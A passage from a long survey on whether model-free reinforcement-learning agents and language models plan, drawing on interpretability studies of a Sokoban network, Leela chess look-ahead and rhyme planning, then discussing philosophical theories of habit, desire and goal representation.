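In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on this game with ordinary model-free learning. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square in each of three layers. Before each move, the network updates all three layers three times, mostly by passing information between neighbouring squares. It has no component designed to serve as a model or a search tree.

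Guez and colleagues judged planning by what an agent can do. In their view, a planner should cope with new situations, learn from limited data and make good use of extra time to think. If a network had learned from examples to copy a planner almost perfectly, they preferred not to disqualify it on the basis of its inner workings.

Their network did well on all three. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99 per cent of levels it had not trained on. An agent designed to run forward simulations solved 84 per cent, and a network built to mirror a standard planning algorithm solved 56 per cent. Their network had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven. When the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, to let it process the same picture repeatedly, it solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty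 levels.

Planning would produce these results, but so might a very good collection of rules of thumb.

### Finding the plan and editing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues examined the internal workings of a network of the same design. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This definition doesn't require a separate model.

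The researchers suspected that the network stored its plan in its internal copy of the board, recording for each square which way it would next push a box from there. To check, they trained linear probes. A probe takes the network's 32 numbers for one square and computes a weighted sum of them for each of five answers: up, down, left, right and never. The highest sum gives the probe's answer. They fitted the weights to what the agent went on to do in 3,000 games and tested the probes on 1,000 more. The probes predicted the agent's later moves much better than similar probes given only the board. Without this comparison, the probes' accuracy might have meant only that a probe can compute a sensible route from the board.

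When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some levels, the network first planned a shorter route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one. It also made plans in levels where walls appeared and disappeared, though it had not been trained on such levels.

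A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plan to test whether it affects the agent's behaviour. Each of the probe's answers has its own 32 weights, and adding them to the network's numbers for a square pushes the network towards that answer. The researchers built two sets of 200 levels, each level with a short and a long route. The routes were for the agent to walk in the first set and for pushing a box in the second. In each level, they added the weights for "never" along the short route and those for a direction at the start of the long one. After edits to the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases in the first set and 80.6 per cent in the second. Edits that used weights from untrained probes succeeded in only 27.8 and 4.1 per cent.

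Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried similar edits on difficult standard levels. Their probe could predict at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing a box's planned direction had the intended effect 49 per cent of the time, compared with only 7 per cent for the agent's own planned direction. The second figure may be lower partly because the agent's own route matters only when it isn't pushing a box. In most cases the network went back to a better plan once the researchers stopped editing, which suggests that it keeps reworking its plan.

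### What the network does with extra time

The probes also show that the plan becomes longer and more accurate while the network stands still, which helps explain why the extra steps are useful. Six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent. On levels that the network could solve only with these steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without them.

The network sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box, even though every step slightly reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues think it learned to do this to continue planning. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at matching moments in other levels, and making it wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The circling works much like arbitration because it is a learned response that gives the planning more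 time, and the network may be able to do this without predicting its own mistakes.

### How a route grows

It was harder to tell whether the network compares different routes. In 2024 the same researchers looked for a stored value for each candidate plan and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network probably refines a plan rather than choosing among several by their predicted value.

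Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then traced the connections inside the network and found that routes compete. Some of the numbers for each square directly represent a planned direction. A high "right" number on a square means that a box there will go right, and it raises the "right" number on the next square, so the route extends one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it, letting another route grow in its place.

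If two routes lead from the same box, the numbers for their different directions suppress each other until only the stronger route remains active. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but within two steps only one was. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

The network depends heavily on these numbers. Clearing the 59 sets that hold planned routes, so that they carried nothing over from the previous step, cut the success rate by 58 per cent. Clearing a random 37 of those sets cut it by 41 per cent, while clearing the 37 other sets cut it by about 11 per cent.

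The network learned by model-free methods and has no built-in model, but it has acquired part of one. Its connections encode that pushing a box right moves it one square right and that a box can't enter a wall. The network uses this information to build and reject routes before it moves, which is decision-time planning.

The network assesses routes crudely, though. Every step reduces the reward, but the numbers don't represent how many steps a route takes. The network usually picks the shorter of two routes because the shorter one joins up first. A target's worth never changed in training, so the network didn't need to learn a separate record of it. It might therefore keep pushing boxes to a target that had lost its worth, and fail a devaluation test even though it plans.

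### Look-ahead in a chess network

The Sokoban network repeats its computation, which gives it time to develop a plan. The network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, must instead pick a move in a single pass through 15 layers. The full program also runs a tree search, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without it in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Without the search, the network still plays at a rating above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess.

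The researchers wanted positions in which the best move makes sense only because of what follows. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved but a smaller version did not. In one, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn has to capture it, and a rook then gives checkmate.

To find out which information the network used, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece. They picked changes that strongly affected the network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced its activity for one square in one layer with the activity from the changed position. If this made the network less likely to choose the right move, the replaced activity had held information the network needed.

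The destination of the player's second move, the rook's square in this example, was unusually important. Replacing the network's activity for that square in one of the later layers reduced the odds of the right move enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Doing the same to the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the square the researchers had changed, would lower it only to about 37 per cent on average. In positions where the network had found a single best line, a probe could also predict the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy.

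Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead, so the results don't show how often the network uses it. The effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, so some of the mechanism may be specialised for sacrifices. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this depends heavily on the position.

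The network can also look ahead, make a useful forecast, and still play the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles where the network ends up giving the right move a low probability, and argues that learned priors override the look-ahead.

Leela's network had more help in training than the Sokoban network because, as in AlphaZero, it learned to match the results of a search that used the rules of chess. This is close to the case Guez and colleagues imagined, a network trained to copy a planner. In learning to copy the planner's choices, Leela's network seems to have learned some of the planner's method too.

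### Agents that learn how to learn

Recurrent networks can also appear to plan on the two-step task, the game with two spaceships and two planets. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes a network trained by a model-free method on a version of the task in which planning earns more reward than usual. The network's choices were model-based according to the analysis neuroscientists normally apply to people.

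This is an example of meta-learning, in which slow learning produces a faster way to learn. During training, rewards gradually change the network's connections. Afterwards the connections stay fixed, and the network adapts to each new game through activity carried over from one choice to the next. Jane Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the prefrontal cortex works similarly. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) cites later supporting evidence from animals doing a task in which the rewarded option kept switching. Improvement across sessions depended on changes to connections in part of the prefrontal cortex, while learning within a session depended on ongoing activity there.

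But these choices are much weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban experiments. The network may only have learned the rule "after treasure on purple, take ship B", which any model-free learner with enough memory can learn. To test this, an experimenter could swap the ships' usual destinations and show the network several flights with no treasure available. After its next treasure on purple, a network following the rule would still take ship B, while a planner would take ship A.

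### Does competence require a model?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations of it. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent good at pursuing many different goals must have a model of the world, at least in one sense of "model".

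In their theorem, the agent receives a goal along with its observations. A goal is a sequence of conditions, such as "reach the workshop, then press the button", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of conditions in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

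The theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and that its transition probabilities never change. The agent can see the environment's state completely, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent is also deterministic, so it always does the same thing given the same history and goal.

Under these assumptions, an observer can work out the environment's transition probabilities just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does. Suppose the observer wants to know how often a coffee grinder jams, and sets a goal for the robot that uses it. The robot succeeds if it presses the left button first and the grinder then jams at most *k* times in 100 attempts, or if it presses the right button first and the grinder then jams more than *k* times. If the grinder jams one time in ten, a perfect agent presses right when *k* is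 3 and left when *k* is 20. It switches when *k* reaches 10, so the observer can estimate the probability of a jam as 10 in 100.

With an imperfect agent, the estimate may be off. If p is the true probability of a transition, the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The maximum error shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals and fails less often. For example, if p is 0.9 and the agent always does at least 90 per cent as well as possible, the error is at most 0.045 for goals of depth 101 and 0.022 for depth 401. Even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it retains some competence at deep enough goals, although it may miss rare transitions. If the agent's goals concern only the result of its next action, the observer can recover nothing, even when the agent is optimal.

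Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't see everything. The version for partly random agents requires a failure rate below one half. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

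Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This is true if "model-free" means that the agent's policy carries no information about where actions lead. But as they acknowledge, they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

An enormous table could list the right action for every goal and every history. An observer could recover the probability of a jam from the table's answers, just as with a planner, even though the table involves only lookup. A real agent could store such a table only for the smallest environments, so it probably has to compute many of its answers, and predicting consequences is an obvious way to do that. This efficiency argument is reasonable, but it isn't part of the theorem. The theorem also doesn't apply to the Sokoban network, because nobody can give that network a new goal.

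### Language models that write out their plans

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then often use reinforcement learning to train it on tasks such as mathematics problems. They don't need to add a separate model of the world or a search program. After this training, the model may write out an approach, predict where it leads, reject it and try another. Bush and colleagues see a parallel between their Sokoban network, which revises its plans, and DeepSeek-R1, which learned to correct itself partway through its written reasoning.

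Suppose a user asks a language model how to get to two meetings. It writes that the train would arrive too late for the second one and that a car would arrive in time, and it recommends the car. A single network has proposed both options, predicted their results and compared them in writing, whereas MuZero has a separate function for predicting the next state. If the recommendation depends on the written comparison, this is also decision-time planning.

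The network's choice may not depend on the written comparison, because it could have settled on the car before it wrote anything. A researcher can check by changing the text to say that the train arrives in time and the car doesn't, then letting the network continue. If it still recommends the car, the comparison probably didn't determine its choice. If it switches to the train, the comparison can control the answer, though factors that don't appear in the text might also affect it.

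### Do language models plan their rhymes?

A language model might also plan without writing anything down. Researchers have tested this with rhyming couplets, because the second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the first. *What's the plan?* (2026) divides this planning into two parts. In forward planning, the network represents the coming rhyme by the end of the first line. In backward planning, it chooses the words in the middle of the second line so that they lead to that rhyme. The study tested open-weight models on 1,050 lines from ten families of rhymes, and on 500 questions with intended answers. It reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and describes its observations as similar to those of Jack Lindsey and colleagues in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

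Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reached a more sceptical conclusion with models from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the break between the lines in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But replacing the activity at the line break affected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others made almost no use of the rhyme information at the line break and kept drawing on the word at the end of the first line while they wrote the second.

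The two studies measured different things and may both be right. A model could steer the middle of a line towards a rhyme while still getting the rhyme itself from the first line, without storing a plan at the line break. Ma and Rui's finding is a strong reason not to treat a successful probe as proof of a plan. The clearest example of a plan in their experiment is in Gemma-3-27B. These results may not carry over to larger models or to models trained to reason at length.

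Even planning a rhyme requires only limited foresight. A model can choose a word because it leads to "rabbit" without predicting where several possible lines would lead and picking the best. The Sokoban network seems to make that kind of comparison between routes.

### What would be good evidence of foresight?

The Sokoban edits are better evidence of planning than probes alone because they change what the agent does. But they mainly show that the network follows its plan, since a network that picked a route by habit and stored it would also follow an edited route.

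A more informative experiment would edit a predicted consequence and leave the planned moves unchanged. Suppose a network avoids pushing a box left because it predicts that the box will get stuck. If researchers remove that prediction and the network then pushes the box left, the prediction was guiding its choice. The negative numbers that spread back from obstacles in the Sokoban network would be a good target for this experiment.

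Researchers could test whether the network uses the current value of outcomes by training it on levels with red and blue targets and showing it each colour's value at every step. They would then switch off learning and lower the value of red before the agent pushes a box. If the network has foresight, the routes that the probes detect should shift towards blue before the first push, and the agent should follow them. A network could also pass by learning a separate response to each layout and pair of values, so the test should use combinations that never appeared in training. It should also include levels where the agent must move a box out of the way to reach a blue target, because an agent that simply heads for the more valuable colour would fail there.

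## Whether habits and cached values can express desire

A rat that keeps turning left for cheese it no longer wants fails a test of foresight. But it may have wanted the cheese earlier, when the cheese was still good and the same cached value led it to make the same turn. Whether it did depends on what a desire is and what a habit is, and researchers disagree about both.

### Three candidates for a habit

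Most of the theories so far treat a habit as a cached value, like the rat's 4 for turning left. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, propose something simpler, in which an action grows stronger in a situation just because the animal has recently performed it there. In its most basic form, the rule for the action the animal has just taken is:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × (1 − H(s, a))

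H is the strength of the habit, and the rule has no reward term. With α at 0.5, three left turns raise the strength of "left" from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, whether the room holds cheese, carrots or nothing. The Q-learner's value for "left" would stay at 0 if the room were empty. The full model reproduces the main findings about habits, including their insensitivity to devaluation and the effect of reward schedules on how fast they form.

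A creature with only this rule would repeat whatever it happened to do first, so it needs another system to choose well. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, a chapter by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, the habit system learns from every action, including those the goal-directed system chose, so it gradually takes over that system's regular choices. In one simulation, action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was, until the odds reversed after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon learned that B was better. The habit system kept favouring A until long after the reversal, by which time the agent was already choosing B more consistently.

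This theory groups cached values with planning, because both estimate reward, and places habit outside reinforcement learning. Some evidence from people supports it. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people made a response separately from what the response was worth. More repetition produced stronger habits, and the strength of these habits was largely unrelated to value-based measures of habit.

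The third candidate is a fixed sequence of actions that the agent starts as a whole. *Hierarchical Action Control* uses sequences to argue against the value-free theory. It describes rats that learned two sequences, each leading to a different outcome. After one outcome was devalued, the rats performed the sequence leading to it less often, although the individual responses seemed unaffected. If the sequence is the habit, it is not value-free. Miller and colleagues could reply that habit only links the steps, while a goal-directed system decides whether to begin. Sequences also pose a problem for the cached-value theory. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, describe planned choice among sequences as a rival explanation for behaviour that researchers had attributed to model-free learning.

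### Learning from reward without storing its value

The psychologist Anne Collins has tested whether people's learning from reward involves cached values at all. Her paper *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning* (2025) analyses seven datasets with 594 participants. In the basic task, people learn which of three keys goes with each picture, with feedback after every press. Each block has between two and six pictures. People can hold the answers for two pictures in working memory but not for six, so with six they also need a slower kind of learning.

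Researchers had usually modelled the slower kind as model-free reinforcement learning, in which pressing a wrong key should make a person less likely to press it again for the same picture. Each picture has two wrong keys, so whenever someone made a mistake, Collins counted how often they had already made that mistake and how often they had made the other one. In small blocks, people tended to avoid the mistake they had made before. In blocks of six, this tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that had such blocks. Late in learning, people in two datasets even favoured the mistake they had made more often. Careless responding can't explain this, because enough of it to produce the pattern would have made people much less accurate than they were.

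The best model combined working memory with a habit that grows stronger after every press, right or wrong. It fitted better than models that combined working memory with cached values, including in a version of the task where the feedback was sometimes misleading. If a key starts with a strength of 0.33 and the learning rate is 0.3, a wrong press raises the habit to about 0.53, whereas it would lower a cached value to about 0.23.

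Collins also simulated the model on a choice between two options, one of which was rewarded more often. The habit alone did no better than chance. When working memory had half the control, the model chose the better option often enough to strengthen the habit of choosing it, and the habit's choices came to resemble those of a cached-value learner. So an agent can acquire a steady habit of choosing the more rewarding option even though the habit contains no record of past rewards.

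It would be premature to drop cached values. A model with all three processes fitted worse but could still reproduce the pattern of mistakes, so cached values may exist but have little influence on this task. Collins also notes that later tests without feedback, where working memory can't help, give results that agree with standard reinforcement-learning accounts. Other studies still model the task with cached values, including *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning*. According to *Dual process impairments in reinforcement learning and working memory systems underlie learning deficits in physiological anxiety*, such models can reproduce the results of the later test only if working memory and reinforcement learning interact during learning. People also see each picture only 10 to 15 times, which is far less practice than they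 get from a daily drive to work.

Still, Collins has support from Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Daw and Miller. They used neural networks to search for the best form of each part of a learning model, and found that models needed flexible memories of the past to predict people's choices well. This counts against theories in which learning only adjusts a single number up or down.

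### The case against desire

The argument that a cached value can't express a desire has four premises:

1. A desire has an object. Whoever wants must want something, such as cheese or a warm bed.
2. A cached value records an amount of reward but not what provides it.
3. An action expresses a desire for a result only if some state that has that result as its object helps to produce the action.
4. When the rat turns left by habit, only cached values produce the turn.

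If all four are true, the turn expresses no desire for cheese.

The first premise seems true. Even when a person is hungry for nothing in particular, only some things would satisfy the hunger.

There are two objections to the second. One is that every entry in the Q-learner's table belongs to an action, so perhaps the rat wants to *turn left*, as someone may feel an urge to check a phone without wanting any particular message. This may be right, but the conclusion still holds, because a desire to turn left isn't a desire for what the turn brings. The other objection is that the value is about cheese because cheese produced it. But an equally rewarding drink would have produced the same value, so being about cheese in this sense makes no difference to what the rat does.

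Real animals may not fit the premise as neatly as a Q-learner does. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* reviews experiments in which a cue associated with a particular outcome prompts the action that used to earn that outcome. Since the cue favours one action over another, something in the process must distinguish the outcomes. Eating one's fill of a food doesn't weaken this tendency, but a strong and complete devaluation does. An automatic tendency can therefore be linked to a particular outcome yet unaffected by small changes in its value.

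Dickinson's account of goal-directed action requires the animal to represent the result as a goal and act on its current value, which is more than just having an object. A value-free habit is further from meeting this requirement than a cached value because it doesn't even record the amount of reward. A fixed sequence of actions could meet it if the agent starts the sequence to get its result.

The third and fourth premises are more open to challenge. Someone who thinks habits can express desire can look for the object of the desire in how the animal learned or in what it finds rewarding, rather than in the table of values.

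### The case for desire

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that learning from reward could turn an internal signal into a reason for acting. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains Dretske's theory with the example of a bird whose visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Pecking in that state brings tasty food, so the bird learns to peck whenever it is in that state. The connection between the state and pecking formed partly because the state occurs when red pellets are present. For Dretske, the state therefore represents red pellets, and what it represents helps to explain why the bird pecks.

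If this works, a habit can have content without a model. But the content concerns what is in front of the bird, which makes the state more like a belief than a desire. A rat at the junction could have a state that represents "I am at the junction" in the same way and still have nothing that represents cheese. To find the desire, Dretske looked at what reinforces the animal.

Timothy Schroeder built a theory of desire on that idea in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). People associate desire with motivation, pleasure and reward, and Schroeder holds that reward is the essential one. Roughly, a creature desires something if representing that thing tends to produce the signal that drives its reward learning. In the maze, the desire would be whatever makes the rat's brain respond to the taste of cheese with a reward of 4. This desire has an object, and it shaped the value of turning left.

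On Schroeder's view, then, a model-free learner can want things, but its cached values are not desires. When illness has made cheese disgusting, the taste no longer produces a reward signal, so the rat no longer desires cheese. Yet "left" still has a cached value of 4, which is more like a trace of the rat's former desire.

Habits can more easily count as desires under dispositional theories. Robert Stalnaker defended a version in *Inquiry* (1984) in which wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A rat that reliably gets to the cheese from several starting points seems to meet this condition, whatever mechanism it uses. But it is hard to say what the rat wants. Suppose it learns by Q-learning and has found cheese on the left. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the right, the rat keeps turning left for a while and eventually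 follows the cheese. If the experimenter instead replaces the cheese with an equally rewarding drink, the rat keeps turning left indefinitely. So the rat is disposed to turn left in the short run and to collect reward in the long run, and neither disposition is specifically about cheese.

Butlin makes a more modest claim than one about desire. He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents with goals, and that systems trained by supervised learning, which learn from examples with the right answers attached, are not. AlexNet, a network that labels photographs, learns to output "panda" when shown a panda, which satisfies Dretske's conditions. But its output has no effect on which picture comes next. A Q-learner that plays a video game can learn to make a scoreless move because it leads to a position where points are available. Butlin requires learning to be sensitive to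 how actions contribute to reward over a whole series of them. A program that only learns which of several levers gives the most reward doesn't meet this requirement, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation it faces next.

The two-room rat has a goal in Butlin's sense, since turning left was worth learning only for what it led to. But Butlin says this is not the sense psychologists use when they contrast goal-directed action with habit. His argument can be sound even if the rat has no desire for cheese.

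*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) offers a related defence, arguing that a model-free agent can intend a result even though it acts in the fast, automatic way that psychologists call System 1. This matters in practice because some harms, such as deception, are defined partly by intent. The paper draws on the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who proposed asking whether an action would be a failure if the result didn't come about, and it treats the reward function as the agent's aim.

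When an expected reward doesn't arrive, a Q-learner gets a negative prediction error, which is something like a response to failure. But it would get no error if an equally rewarding drink replaced the cheese. By Duff's test, its aim would therefore be a certain amount of reward rather than cheese in particular.

### Five hard cases

The theories agree about a hungry planner that turns towards food, so harder cases are needed to distinguish them. The fourth row, wanting without liking, uses a distinction associated with the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who found that a reward can still attract an animal after it stops giving pleasure.

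| Case | Dickinson: desire for the result? | Schroeder: desire for the result? | Dispositional theory: desire for the result? | Butlin: action by an agent with goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rat presses a lever for food it now avoids | No | No, the food has stopped acting as a reward | Doubtful, since the rat refuses the food when offered it | Yes |
| A driver who has moved house takes the old route home | No | No, arriving there brings no reward | No, the driver turns round on noticing | Yes |
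| A skilled pianist plays a piece without thinking about each note | Yes, for the performance | Yes, if playing it well is rewarding | Yes | Yes |
| A drug user craves a drug but no longer likes it | Yes, if the craving gives the drug its current worth | Yes, if the drug still drives reward learning | Yes | Yes |
| A trained network acts with its learning switched off | Only if it represents results and their current worth | Probably not | Yes, if it still pursues the result | Yes, if it learned by reinforcement |

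The first two rows favour the case against desire. Even on theories that allow creatures without models to have desires, there is no desire for the devalued food. Duff's test also implies that the driver has no desire to go to the old house, since the driver would regard arriving there as a mistake.

An action can be automatic and still express a desire. *Action sequence learning, habits, and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* lists several marks of habit, including fast execution, unvarying form and little mental effort, and reports that people who practised sequences on a phone app came to perform them with all of these marks. A pianist's scales have the same marks, but the pianist chose the piece and would stop if the audience left or the conductor asked for something else. Likewise, the rats that learned two sequences were sensitive to the outcome when choosing between them,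 even though their separate responses seemed habitual.

Drug users can crave a drug without enjoying it. This is often taken as proof that wanting can be blind, but it doesn't make craving a habit. *The Addict in Us all* distinguishes the cravings that produce addiction from the habits that addiction produces, and says that either can influence behaviour without the other. A user who craves heroin wants heroin in particular, so the craving has an object. A smoker who lights a cigarette without noticing may crave nothing. Dayan (2021), in *When will's wont wants wanting*, also lists liking versus wanting separately from model-based versus model-free control.

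Smokers are also a problem for dispositional theories of desire. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, report that about 70 per cent of smokers say they want to quit but fewer than one in ten succeed each year. If steadily pursuing something were enough for wanting it, nearly all of them would want to smoke. Many probably do, while also wanting to quit, but continuing to smoke isn't enough to show this, because a habit could produce the same behaviour.

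The theories disagree most about a network whose learning has been switched off. Butlin says it is still an agent, because an output counts as an action if the right kind of learning produced it. The paper on intent attributes intent only to the agent and its training environment together, because the agent's policy no longer changes. Schroeder's theory seems to imply that the network wants nothing, because nothing now acts on it as a reward.

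That implication looks wrong for people. If a drug blocked someone's reward learning for an afternoon, she would presumably still want lunch. Schroeder could answer that her brain would still produce the reward signal, and the drug would only block the signal's usual effect. When engineers deploy a network, they usually remove the signal as well as turning off learning, so the two cases differ.

Butlin's view also has an awkward consequence. Suppose engineers use supervised learning to train one network to copy another's every move. Although the two then behave identically, Butlin counts only the original as an agent, because only its training was sensitive to where actions led. A dispositional theorist would treat them alike. Butlin's answer is reasonable as an account of why each network acts as it does, since the original learned its moves from their results and the copy learned them from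 examples. It is less convincing as an account of what either network wants now.

### Can a habit inherit a desire?

Most useful habits begin with a desire. A driver first takes the left fork to get home, and a thousand trips later takes it without thinking. Perhaps the habit inherits the original desire, so the turn still expresses it.

One defense of this appeals to history. In *Two kinds of purposive action*, Butterfill describes philosophers he calls Teleologists, who hold that an action's function can explain why it is the right thing to do. On Ruth Millikan's version, the function comes from the past successes that explain why the action keeps recurring. The left turn recurs because it used to get the driver home, so its function is to get the driver home, even when the driver is thinking only about the radio.

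But a habit might inherit a function in this sense without being a desire. Natural selection gave hearts the function of pumping blood, but hearts have no desires.

Value-free habits weaken even the claim that a habit inherits its purpose from an earlier desire. In Millikan's account, an action recurs because it succeeded, whereas a value-free habit recurs because the action was frequent. Success matters only indirectly, by making a goal-directed system choose the action more often. In Collins's model, pressing the wrong key for a picture also strengthens the habit of pressing it, so a person can form that habit while trying to press the right key. Nobody ever wanted the result of the wrong key, so the habit cannot have inherited its purpose from a desire for that result.

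Habits also don't record motives. Suppose the driver took the left fork for years to visit a bakery and then, after it closed, to collect a child from school. The habit system recorded many left turns, but not which were for the bakery and which were for the school.

The value-free habit resembles Butlin's second network because it copies choices that another system made for the sake of their results. But Butlin attributes goals to whole systems, and the habit and the system it copies belong to the same driver. The driver can have goals even if the habit on its own has none.

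This suggests a better explanation of why ordinary habits seem to express desires. The driver still wants to get home, which is why they set out and why they will change route if the road is closed. A desire can guide action in this way without deliberation, as in Butterfill's example of someone who runs for a bus. The runner may be unable to say whether they meant to reach the bus before it left or to make the bus driver see them and wait, but they are still running to catch it. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, find something similar in data on action slips, the mistakes people make when habit takes over. Situations activate habitual responses whatever people's goals are, but people can also use these responses to pursue a goal.

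On this account the habit serves a desire the driver has now, so it doesn't need to inherit one. A change in the desire can show whether the desire was guiding the action. If the driver moves house and immediately starts taking the right fork, the wish to get home was guiding the turns, or could at least override the habit. If the driver keeps turning left, the habit was running by itself on those later trips, and it may have been doing so for years before the move, when turning left happened to lead home.

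## Represented goals and whether they are the agent's own

A driver who turns left by habit may still be heading home because they want to get there. An artificial agent would have to store a want like that somewhere, and usually a designer or user puts it there. Whether the goal is the agent's own depends partly on where it is stored and how it affects the agent's choices.

### Four places for a goal

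"The agent's goal" can refer to four different things, and changing one of them doesn't automatically change the others.

| Where the goal is | What it contains | What changes if someone rewrites it |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's reward function | A rule that scores what has happened | Nothing, until the agent learns from the new scores |
| A learned reward predictor | The agent's forecast of the score for an event it imagines | The next plan, if the search reaches that event |
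| A value function | The agent's estimate of all the reward still to come | The next choice, though further learning may undo the change |
| A goal input | A description of the result to bring about | The next action, if the agent has learned to pursue results of that kind |

If a designer changes the reward, a planner goes on using its old reward predictor until it has experienced the new scores. It is therefore often wrong to say that a trained agent is trying to maximise its reward. The reward function shaped what the agent learned, but the agent acts on what it learned. (Active inference stores goals somewhere else again, in prior preferences, a probability distribution over observations.)

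*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that researchers use "goal" to mean either getting as much return as possible or a particular accomplishment, such as grasping a spoon. Most of the dispute about whether a goal is the agent's own concerns the second kind.

### Learning from missed shots

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the fourth entry in the table, the policy takes a goal *g* as input along with the state, so it becomes π(a | s, g), and the value of an action becomes Q(s, a, g). One network can then learn to reach many goals. The agent usually gets a reward of −1 at every step until it meets the goal.

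An untrained agent almost never reaches a difficult goal, so every reward is −1 and it has nothing to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player who shoots and misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm would learn little except that the shot failed, but the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The paper's method lets the agent learn this too, by storing each attempt once with the original goal and again with a goal that the attempt did reach. This works because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do.

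They tested the idea on a puzzle in which the agent must turn one row of 0s and 1s into another by flipping one digit at a time. Suppose the row is 000 and the target is 110. The agent flips the third digit and then the first, so it fails by ending at 101. When the method replays this attempt with 101 as the target, the last flip counts as a success, and the agent learns how to get from 001 to 101. Relabelling raised the longest row that a deep Q-learning agent could solve from 13 digits, which can be arranged in 8,192 ways, to 50 digits, which can be arranged in over a quadrillion. The researchers also used the method to train a simulated robot arm to push, slide and pick up objects, and the learned policies then worked on a real arm.

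The simplest version of relabelling replaces an attempt's goal with the state the attempt ended in. *GCHR* (2025) gives a more general rule, which lets the new goal for any step be any state the agent reached from that step on. But relabelling doesn't help the agent reach places it never visits. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) explains that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with distance, so an agent with distant goals has only failed attempts to learn from.

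An agent trained this way has many goals in its memory that it never pursued, such as 101, which nobody aimed at. Some of the philosophers who defend habits think that an agent's purposes come from its history of success. This agent's history is an odd one for that view, because much of the success that shaped the agent came from rewriting the records of its failures.

### Can a reward express every goal?

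The reward hypothesis holds that all goals amount to maximising expected total reward. If it is true, a designer can give an agent any goal by choosing the right reward function.

The hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is just a desired way of behaving. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that the designer can then give +1 whenever the agent does what the desired policy would do and −1 whenever it doesn't. However, such a reward doesn't specify what the behaviour is for.

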